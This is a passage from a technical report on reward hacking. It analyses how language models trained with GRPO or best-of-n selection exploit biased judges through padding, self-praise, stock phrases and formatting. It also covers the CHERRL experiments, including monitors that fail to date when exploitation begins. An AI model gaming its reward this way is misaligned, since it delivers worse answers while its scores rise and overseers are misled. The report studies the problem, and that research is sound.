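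Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent received 10 points for completing a task, plus a small reward for predicting what it would observe next. Early in training, many groups contained only failures, so the prediction reward supplied most of the differences between answers. Training failed in every run that kept this reward and the ordinary division without a filter or similar safeguard. The ALFWorld agents ended up predicting almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

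Wang then varied the coefficient on the prediction reward from 0.01 to 0.1. Each time, the largest advantages had a magnitude between about 7 and 9, and success ended at 1% or below. These advantages exceed 1.73 because this implementation pools up to 200 steps from a group before dividing. When Wang removed only the division, success ended at 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of agents trained without the prediction reward. When Wang kept the division but dropped the groups in which every attempt failed, success ended at 39.6%. A random reward with the same variance, which the agents couldn't influence, reduced success to 23.4% but never caused a complete collapse, which fits the difference between noise and bias. Most of these variants had a single run each, and Wang added the prediction reward deliberately, so it wasn't a judge's error. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't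 measure how often it matters with real judges.

Liu and colleagues published the best-known criticism of the division in 2025. They call the problem a "question-level difficulty bias", because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, since their rewards have a small spread. Their replacement, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide. In the group of eight, the advantages become 0.75b and −0.25b, so a small bonus has a small effect again.

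Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each answer. This division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per word than a short one. Training can therefore lengthen wrong answers even if the judge has no length bias. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. If answers grow longer during a GRPO run, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge favors length.

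The evidence that removing the division by the spread helps is mixed. He et al. trained an image generator to render text, using a text-recognition score as the reward. An aesthetic score that they didn't train on fell from 5.07 to 4.67 with the division and only to 4.88 without it, while the text scores were almost equal. Removing the division and adding a KL penalty gave an aesthetic score of 5.08, but the text score dropped from 0.92 to 0.86.

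On open-ended tasks, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division, but it measured both with the training reward, which would also rise if the model exploited a bias. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, found that leaving out the division made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference on school mathematics. After 80 steps with a billion-parameter model, accuracy was 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs with Dr. GRPO and 0.526 with the standard method, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The division may have little to magnify in short runs on problems with clear right answers.

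### One habit serves many prompts

So far each prompt has had its own probabilities. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Learning that 7 × 8 is 56 may do little for 6 × 9, but learning to add a bold heading can raise the score on both. Small updates towards the heading therefore add up across prompts, while many improvements in content help on few other prompts.

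Li and colleagues studied this sharing in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. They used 64 multiplication problems, with both factors between 2 and 9, and allowed all 100 two-digit strings as answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of wrong answers accepted per problem. They define a wrong answer's universality, u, as the fraction of problems for which the verifier accepts it.

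This verifier gives a wrong answer the same full reward as the correct one, rather than adding a bonus. At the KL optimum, equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other. The wrong answer's share of the accepted probability, averaged over problems, should therefore stay at its starting value of about 0.13. The authors call this share the hack fraction, and any change in it is a departure from the optimum.

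They derive a threshold for the direction of the change. Let V be the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer, and suppose that it is the same on every problem. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its reward exceeds the average by 1 − V, and the update pushes it up. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward falls short by V, and the update pushes it down. If the model gives the answer equally often on all problems and updates carry over equally between them, the total push is proportional to

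u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Sharing therefore makes a wrong answer more likely if the verifier accepts it on more than a fraction V of the problems, and less likely if the verifier accepts it on fewer. Because V rises during training, the same answer can become more likely early on and less likely later. The fuller version of the formula weights u by how often the model gives the answer on each problem and by how strongly the updates carry over.

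The table shows the main results, each averaged over ten runs. The runs with Adam, a standard optimizer, used the smallest step size that nearly maximised the verifier's reward. Plain SGD takes simple gradient steps. The GRPO runs used groups of eight and the division by the spread.

| Training method | Change in hack fraction, wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | Change, accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
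| Adam | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, three times the step size | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain SGD | −0.077 | +0.867 |

In the first row, true accuracy was 97.4% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 84.0% when all shared one. The rise of 0.028 is smaller than its standard error of 0.050, and the ten final hack fractions ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. Under plain SGD, the model ended up giving the shared wrong answer every time. To confirm that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. The hack fraction then hardly depended on universality, and the copies were still 95.9% accurate when all problems shared one wrong answer.

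The direction of the change also depends on the step size. With Adam, all ten runs suppressed the single-problem wrong answer at the three smallest step sizes, and all ten amplified it at the two largest, where training also went badly in other respects. The difference between high and low universality is more robust. Hacking ended higher at high universality in 10 of 11 combinations of method and step size, and training diverged in the remaining one.

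The threshold is only a rough guide. The general formula had the same sign as the exact effect of other problems in 93% of the averages the researchers checked, but in only 70% of individual cases. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes. The model was tiny, and the researchers had put the wrong answers into its initial training. They haven't tested the threshold on a full-sized language model.

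An additive judge bias most resembles the experiment's universal wrong answer, which was accepted as correct on every problem. If the judge rewards bold headings on all prompts, an answer with a heading always scores above an otherwise equal answer without one, and training doesn't discourage headings on any prompt. The updates for the universal wrong answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between problems, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average for correct answers was 0.03.

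As a rough illustration, suppose those similarities applied to a heading and to quality across 64 prompts. Each prompt's push towards the heading would then count about 19 times (1 + 63 × 0.29), and its push towards quality about three times. A bias with an r of 0.4 would raise the score about as fast as quality did. Language models won't have these exact figures, and some improvements in quality, such as a habit of checking arithmetic, also help on many prompts. But r measured on separate prompts can understate how quickly training will pick up a general habit.

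A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the optimum, which isn't always an improvement. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without the penalty suppressed the wrong answers, so raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of correcting a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors, so the two corrections were equal by error count. At the smaller step size, however, accuracy reached 98.7% after they removed the shared answer and 90.9% after they removed the problem-specific ones. At a step size three times larger, the gap was 38 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.

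## When does true quality stall or fall?

A biased judge can make selection less effective without lowering true quality. In the normal model, quality still rises with n, and at a ceiling it stalls. Quality falls only if the biased feature makes answers worse or the highest scores come mostly from the judge's errors.

### When the feature makes answers worse

Suppose each extra word costs k points of true quality, because it wastes the reader's time or buries the answer. If C is the quality of the content apart from its length, then Q = C − kF and

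S = Q + bF = C + (b − k)F.

The score includes true quality, Q, so it already counts the harm from added words, but the bonus outweighs that harm whenever b is greater than k. Selection and training then favour longer answers, and each added word raises the score by b − k points while lowering true quality by k.

If content and length are independent and normal, the change in true quality is proportional to

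σ_C² − k(b − k)σ_F²,

where σ_C is the spread of content quality. The harm, k(b − k)σ_F², is greatest when k is half of b. Padding that costs little does little damage, and padding that costs nearly as much as its bonus is hardly worth adding. Even in the worst case the harm is only b²σ_F²/4, so quality falls from the outset only if the spread of the bonus is more than twice the spread of content quality. A smaller bias can still lower quality later in training, once content has little left to gain.

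Take again the training run in which content starts 2 points below its ceiling and closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 per step. When padding cost nothing, answers grew by 20 words per step, which earned 0.04 points. Now let each word cost 0.001 points, half of its 0.002-point bonus. This halves the net reward for a word, so training adds only 10 words per step. After t steps,

rise in true quality = 2(1 − e^(−0.1t)) − 0.01t

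rise in score = 2(1 − e^(−0.1t)) + 0.01t.

| Step | Extra words | Gain in content | Cost of padding | Rise in true quality | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 30 | 300 | 1.90 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

True quality peaks at step 30, although the judge's score rises throughout. By step 200 the padding has cancelled the whole improvement in content, and after that the answers are worse than the original model's.

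It is a simplification to assume that each extra word lowers quality by the same amount, k. The first hundred extra words may do no harm, while the second thousand may do a great deal. If the harm from each additional word grows with length, training stops adding words when that harm reaches b, the judge's bonus per word. Training also stops adding words if the judge's bonus levels off and the bonus for the next word falls below k.

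If the judge makes no other errors, the winner of best-of-n can be worse than the best answer in the sample only by the difference between their bonuses, because the winner must have scored at least as high. If a bold heading is worth half a point, favoring headings can therefore lower the winner's quality by at most half a point, however many answers the developer draws and however harmful headings are. The limit is much looser for length, since a difference of 4,500 words is worth nine points, enough to lift the worst answer on a scale of 1 to 10 level with the best.

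### The measured overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of falling quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

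The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(A − B ln d).

A and B are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under that formula, quality peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so quality declines slowly as n increases. If quality peaked at n = 100, it would return to its starting value at about five million samples.

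Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the best gold score for a given divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, but it reached a higher peak gold score. At equal proxy scores the two methods gave similar gold scores, so reinforcement learning did no more damage for the same gain in these experiments, although it can exploit some biases further.

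Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because the expected gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after more words stop helping. They report in a footnote that they had seen optimized models give very long answers where people would prefer short ones. This is the direct-cost case, with k negative for short answers and positive for long ones.

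Length probably doesn't explain all of the decline in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and measured quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The win rates followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

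Quality can also stall because the judge learned from too little data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as having independent, normally distributed quality with spread σ. They prove that, with M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

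where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit, because the comparisons carry too little information about which answers are best. Doubling the data raises the logarithm by at most 0.7 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain.

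### When the error has a heavy tail

Quality can stop improving even if the biased feature does no harm and is independent of quality. The cause is then the upper tail of the error, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if its large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Incomes and insurance losses are examples.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty gives little protection against such errors. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. Training could raise that fraction to one in a thousand and leave the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. The mean score would rise by about 2 points, at a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same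 rise would take 2 nats. At least 99.9% of the answers would be as good or bad as before, so mean quality would hardly change. Training could achieve the same gain in score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by moving a smaller fraction of answers to higher scores.

Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when optimization raises the score without limit but leaves quality no better than the original model's. They also proved that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit. Whether training would find the bad low-KL solutions depends on its dynamics, and they think the KL divergence would more likely grow along with the score.

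Real quality usually has a maximum, and Gui and colleagues analyzed that case for best-of-n. To understand their results, suppose half of the answers are correct and worth 1 point, the rest are worth 0, and the judge adds an independent error to each. A score of 10 could come from a wrong answer with an error of 10 or a correct one with an error of 9. The odds that the answer is correct depend on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

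If errors are normal with a spread of 1 point, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than one of 9, so an answer that scores this high is almost certainly correct. Laplace errors have a density that falls exponentially on both sides of zero. With a scale of 1 point, each additional point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large it already is. If errors are heavy-tailed, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than one of 9, and an error of 100 is only 1.04 times rarer than one of 99. The table gives the fraction of answers with a given score that are correct.

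| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

The logarithm of this factor is the price, in nats, of explaining one more point of score by error instead of quality. As scores grow, the price rises without limit for normal errors, stays constant for Laplace errors and falls to zero for heavy-tailed ones. Gui and colleagues prove that the quality of the best-of-n winner therefore behaves in three ways as n grows:

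- With normal errors, it climbs to the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the original average and the maximum. A more accurate judge has a higher plateau. With a scale of half a point in the example, 88% of winners are eventually correct instead of 73%.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the original average.

In the third case, more samples help at first. With Student's t errors in the example, the fraction of correct winners peaks at n = 11, then falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 54% at n = 10,000. The peak is at n = 5 with one degree of freedom and at n = 22 to 24 with five. The amount of noise mainly affects the height of the peak, not its position.

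To apply this to a biased judge, we treat the bonus bF as the error. For the word-counting judge, whether quality keeps improving as n grows then depends on how often the model writes extremely long answers. If lengths are normally distributed, quality keeps improving. If they follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of length is normal, the tail is heavy and quality eventually returns to the average. In practice, a maximum answer length limits the bonus. Once several answers in a sample have reached the limit, their bonuses are equal and the judge can choose the best of them. Quality then rises again, though possibly only at values of n larger than a developer would use.

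A yes-or-no feature, such as the presence of bold headings, has no tail, so the theory gives no reason to expect a small fixed bonus for it to push quality back to its original average.

### When errors are widest for poor answers

The results so far assume that the judge's errors have the same distribution for good and bad answers. Under that assumption, quality can return to the original average in the limit but can't end below it. If errors vary more for poor answers, selection can do worse than a random choice, even when all the errors are normally distributed.

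Suppose again that half of the answers are worth 1 point and half are worth 0. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the good answers and 1 point for the poor ones. The share of good answers then falls from 77% among those that score 1 to 6% among those that score 3. To score 3, a good answer needs an error of 2 points, which is four standard deviations. A poor answer needs an error of 3 points, but that is only three standard deviations and therefore much more likely.

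The probability of a normally distributed error falls exponentially with the square of its size in standard deviations. At extreme scores, a difference in spread therefore outweighs any fixed difference in quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the winner's quality tends to the quality level with the widest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. Yano and colleagues have a corresponding result for tasks with right or wrong answers. A length bonus alone can produce this effect if wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones.

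Even making a judge more accurate on some answers can cause true quality to fall. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is normally distributed and the judge makes normally distributed errors on middling answers but none on very good or very bad ones. As selection becomes stricter, the mean quality of the selected answers returns to average, because excellent answers are scored accurately while a few middling ones score higher by chance. If the judge made the same errors on every answer, quality would rise without limit. The favourable result for light tails therefore depends on the judge overrating excellent answers as often as mediocre ones.

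### Why a defect in the top 1% of scores stays hidden

The winner of best-of-n comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% at n = 4, 10% at n = 10, 63% at n = 100 and 95% at n = 300. If answers in that top 1% are correct 20 percentage points less often than the trend at lower scores would predict, best-of-4 loses 0.8 points of accuracy, best-of-10 loses 1.9 and best-of-100 loses 12.7. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ of scores mainly affects accuracy once n is near 1/δ.

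An accuracy benchmark is just as unlikely to reveal it. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%, so even if the judge misordered every such pair, its accuracy would fall by no more than two points.

For example, suppose the word-counting judge has no noise and quality is normal with a spread of 1 point. All answers have the same length, except that 1% end with an extra 5,000-word appendix. The appendix neither helps nor harms the reader, but the judge adds 10 points for it. The judge misorders only 1% of pairs. Length has a spread of about 500 words, so r is about 1. The normal formula predicts that selection keeps 71% of the possible quality gain at every n.

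| n | Chance that some answer has the appendix | Rise in quality | Rise with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.54 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.09 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.83 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.50 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Quality peaks near n = 25 and then falls by almost half, because a sample of 100 or 200 often contains only one or two answers with the appendix, and the judge picks one of them however good the other answers are. Quality recovers at larger n, once the sample contains enough answers with the appendix for the judge to pick a good one. It would not recover if appendices had no maximum length and the distribution of their lengths had a heavy tail.

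A true-quality curve that rises throughout the tested range may still fall beyond it. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some n, another curve exists that is almost identical up to that point but later returns to the average. A developer who has tested best-of-64 therefore can't conclude that best-of-1,000 is safe.

### How often do judges fail this way?

Gui and colleagues first checked the theory by simulation. They tested 162 combinations of three quality distributions, nine types of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, drawing 20,000 sets of up to 512 answers for each. In the 54 combinations that used their main distribution, where quality is spread evenly between two limits, neither normal nor Laplace errors ever caused quality to decline. Student's t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom caused a decline at every level of correlation.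 With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 answers, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

A better judge delayed the decline without preventing it. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and shrank the subsequent drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. When errors were widest for poor answers, quality fell in four of six simulations. In the worst, it ended below random choice. In another, the judge ordered 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality fell by 0.6 standard deviations from its peak. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but the researchers chose the errors, so the results aren't evidence of which errors real judges make.

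Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. Accuracy showed a statistically supported decline in only one of the 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and scoring condition. When the Tulu-3 reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the question, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8) by n = 256. When the same model scored the answers with the question, accuracy fell half a point from its peak, which is indistinguishable from zero.

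The failure depended on the input format as well as the missing question. In the failing condition, the researchers presented each answer as if it were the user's message. When they kept the normal format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, the drop was 0.8 points and again indistinguishable from zero. The top-scoring 1% of answers were slightly shorter than the rest, so a simple length bias doesn't explain the failure. A real reward model can therefore be unreliable at the top of its range, but this failure required an input format that no developer would choose.

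The broadest test used public data released in 2024, with 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five tasks. Thirteen reward models had scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task. In 59 of these, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, improved accuracy up to n = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. The evidence of harm was weaker for the remaining two.

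The six reward models behind these failures ordered between 39% and 54% of program pairs correctly, about as well as guessing or worse, so an accuracy test on the same task would have exposed the problem. Their highest-scoring wrong programs do look like the products of a bias towards polish. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have explanatory text around the code, but less likely to include examples or checks. Gui and colleagues present these only as correlations. The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B's top-scored programs were correct more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, and less often when Claude 3 Haiku had.

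As a control, the researchers included a deliberately crude judge that rewards verbosity. Its top-scored answers were worse than average on all five tasks, so length and correctness were related in this data. On four of the five tasks, the learned reward models' top-scored answers were not worse than average, which is evidence that the models' biases on those tasks were too weak to reverse the gain from selection.

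Direct evidence about tails supports the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to random text and to a chat model's answers. The scores looked light-tailed, and those for the chat model's answers were close to normal, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Putting the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have taken about 13 nats and raised the mean reward by less than 0.03 points. If reward models generally have light tails, something else must have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors and true quality weren't independent. One example of such dependence is a feature that earns the bonus but also makes the answer worse. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier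 tails than the public ones.

These tests are good evidence that correctness does not necessarily collapse when a developer uses a biased judge to choose among many samples. They cover at most 256 samples on mathematics and 32 on the other tasks, so they would not have detected a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores. They also measure only whether an answer is correct. A correct solution with 2,000 words of padding counts as fully correct, so the tests would miss most of the direct harm from length.

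## What happened in training runs with a biased judge?

If the additive model is right, a larger bonus should make a feature spread faster, a rare feature should go unnoticed for a long time, and training should carry a bias further than best-of-n does. Several groups have trained models against biased judges, some deliberately and at least one by accident. Most measured prevalence and some also measured quality, but only *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured something close to the bias share.

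### A clean score plus a known bonus

The bias-injection experiments by Wang and colleagues are the most direct test, because the researchers set the bias themselves. Their setup is called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). One judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checks for one particular feature, and answers that have it get an extra 0.5 points. Both judges use the model Qwen3.5-27B.

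The researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench consists of medical questions. They rewarded four features on each dataset, each in a separate run: particular words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The rewarded words were "empower" and related words on VerInstruct and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench.

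Six of the eight runs ended in exploitation. The researchers used two signals to date its onset. The average bonus per answer had to reach a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 points, which means 16 to 24% of all answers had the feature, since the full bonus is 0.5. The feature's prevalence among answers that scored at least 0.99 in total had to reach a threshold between 15 and 30%. The researchers tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

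| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | not reported |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrase | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
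| HealthBench | Three-part format | none | not reported |

Both signals measure prevalence, so either can appear while the clean score is still rising. The researchers report that after onset the clean score typically levelled off or fell while the total kept rising, which means the marginal bias share was about 100% or more. They tracked the clean score and the bonus separately, so the overall bias share can be calculated from their logs, but they didn't report it.

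The benchmark scores measure quality. For the VerInstruct runs, the benchmark is IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. The original model scored 31.7 on it, and a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8 and 47.4. All six exploited runs ended below the run without a bonus, and four ended below the original model. In the additive model, a feature that is independent of quality can slow the improvement in quality but can't reverse it, so the feature probably made the answers worse in those four runs. For example, a paragraph of self-praise might break a length limit. The paper reports one run per setting, so small differences between scores mean little.

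The damage didn't always show up on general benchmarks. The VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored nearly ten points lower on IFBench than the model trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model doing the comparing shares some of the trained preferences.

A developer normally sees only the total score, so the researchers also tested whether automated monitors could tell when exploitation began from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. The best monitor, a language-model agent that chose which training steps to inspect and ran its own statistics, was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. All six runs contained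 exploitation, so the test couldn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

### Was the bonus small?

A bonus of 0.5 points is large on this scale. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the bonus was at least as large as the standard deviation of the clean scores. Wang and colleagues don't report it, but if it was 0.25, the bonus was twice as large. The clean judge's scores differed from two authors' ratings by 0.095 points on average, so the bonus was also about five times the judge's typical error.

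The bias ratio r could still have been small at the start. A feature that appears in 1% of answers has a spread of 0.1, which gives the bonus a spread of 0.05 points. If clean scores have a spread of 0.25, r is 0.2 at that stage and reaches 1 by the time half of the answers have the feature. CHERRL therefore tests how a large bonus for an uncommon feature comes to dominate selection, and it provides much less evidence about a bonus of a few hundredths of a point.

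### Why did some features spread sooner?

The researchers attribute the differences in onset to how often each feature accompanied success. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. For the first 60 training steps, they computed an odds ratio by dividing the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among successful answers.

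The ratios were 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise, 0.86 for format, 0.91 and 1.09 for the rewarded words, and 1.02 for tone. On each dataset, features with higher ratios began to increase rapidly earlier. The suggested explanation is that training reinforces whatever appears in successful answers, even features that did not help them succeed. The additive model represents this as the correlation ρ between quality and the feature.

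The predicted effect is too small to explain the whole difference, though. Suppose half of the answers without the feature succeed, and a success is worth 1 point and a failure 0. With an odds ratio of 0.53, 35% of the answers with the feature succeed, so the feature raises an answer's average score by 0.35 points instead of 0.5. With an odds ratio of 1.09, it raises the average score by 0.52 points. Under logistic growth, the first feature would then take about one and a half times as long to spread as the second. The actual onsets on VerInstruct, at steps 478 and 116, differ by a factor of four.

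Rarity could explain the rest. The paper notes that the rewarded words already appeared in some VerInstruct answers before the exploitation became stable, which would have given them a head start. It doesn't report how common each feature was at the start, so its data can't separate the effect of a feature's rarity from the effect of its association with success.

The odds ratios are also unstable. The researchers recalculated them for format and for the HealthBench closing phrase, using three bonus sizes and two time windows, and the ratio for format ranged from 0.86 to 1.07. They say that features with lower ratios took off later at every bonus size. But in five of the six comparisons, format had the higher ratio and still took off at least 183 steps after the phrase. The two runs used different datasets, which may explain the discrepancy. The best support for the finding is that self-praise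 had by far the lowest ratio and took off last on both datasets.

In five of the six runs, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct. To see whether the format was hard to write, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, 300 times. It produced the rewarded words in 100% of trials, the tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%.

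Difficulty of this kind should slow a feature's growth, because failed attempts earn no bonus. If two thirds of attempts succeed, the average bonus for trying falls from 0.5 points to 0.33, and growth should be about a third slower. The observed difference in growth is much larger. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence among high-scoring answers, while the HealthBench phrase went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In log-odds, the phrase grew roughly 26 times as fast. Part of the gap comes from heavier smoothing of the format data, but the success rate on request doesn't fully measure how hard the format was to learn. For example, VerInstruct prompts impose other constraints, some of which may have conflicted with a three-part answer.

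### The two runs without exploitation

The model never learned to exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. The clean score and the total score stayed close together in both runs. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those settings (answers to formatting tasks rarely end with a blessing, for example) and might have emerged with longer training.

This fits the prediction that a rare feature stays invisible for a long time, but it doesn't show whether the feature was rare or never appeared during training. Under logistic growth, a feature that starts in one answer in 10,000 takes only about twice as long to reach half of the answers as one that starts in one answer in 100. A feature that the model never writes during training gets no reward, so longer training would make it spread only if it eventually turned up by chance. Knowing the starting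 prevalence would help separate these explanations here as well.

Both features were exploited on the other dataset, where the bonus was also 0.5 points. So the size of the bonus alone didn't determine the outcome. This is consistent with the model, in which it matters how easily the feature varies among the answers to a given set of prompts.

### What a larger bonus changed

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 points.

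| Bonus | Onset, HealthBench phrase | Steps from 20% to 60% prevalence | Onset, VerInstruct format | Steps from 20% to 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both runs, but by less than the model predicts. Under simple logistic growth, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the bonus, so raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 should have cut the wait by 70%. It fell by 47% for the phrase and 17% for the format. Even these reductions may be overstated. If the researchers kept the same thresholds for the average bonus, the feature had to appear in 27 to 40% of answers to count as onset at a bonus of 0.3, but in only 8 to 12% at a bonus of 1.0.

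The researchers conclude that the speed of spread after onset hardly depends on the size of the bonus, though the phrase took about 50% longer to spread with the smallest bonus than with the other two. GRPO's division by the group's spread partly cancels the size of the bonus, which can explain why the effect wasn't larger. If clean scores have a spread of 0.2 points and 40% of answers have the phrase, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 strengthens the push towards the phrase by only about 56%. That would reduce the 29 steps to about 19, close to the observed 20.

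The results for the format are harder to explain. It reached 20% prevalence at steps 171, 171 and 169 with the three bonuses, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. The researchers take this as evidence that the difficulty of writing the format determines how fast it spreads. But even after GRPO's division, a bonus of 1.0 should have pushed the model towards the format more strongly than a bonus of 0.3. Something other than the bonus may have made the format more common, such as a preference for it in the clean judge. The format's prevalence in the run without a bonus could settle this, but the researchers report only that run's benchmark scores.

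### A reward model biased by a few hundred pairs

The CHERRL researchers wrote the bias into the score by hand, whereas Zhang and colleagues let a reward model learn one from data. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, removed every example that contained the format they were studying, and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one didn't. They then tested the reward model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical apart from the format.

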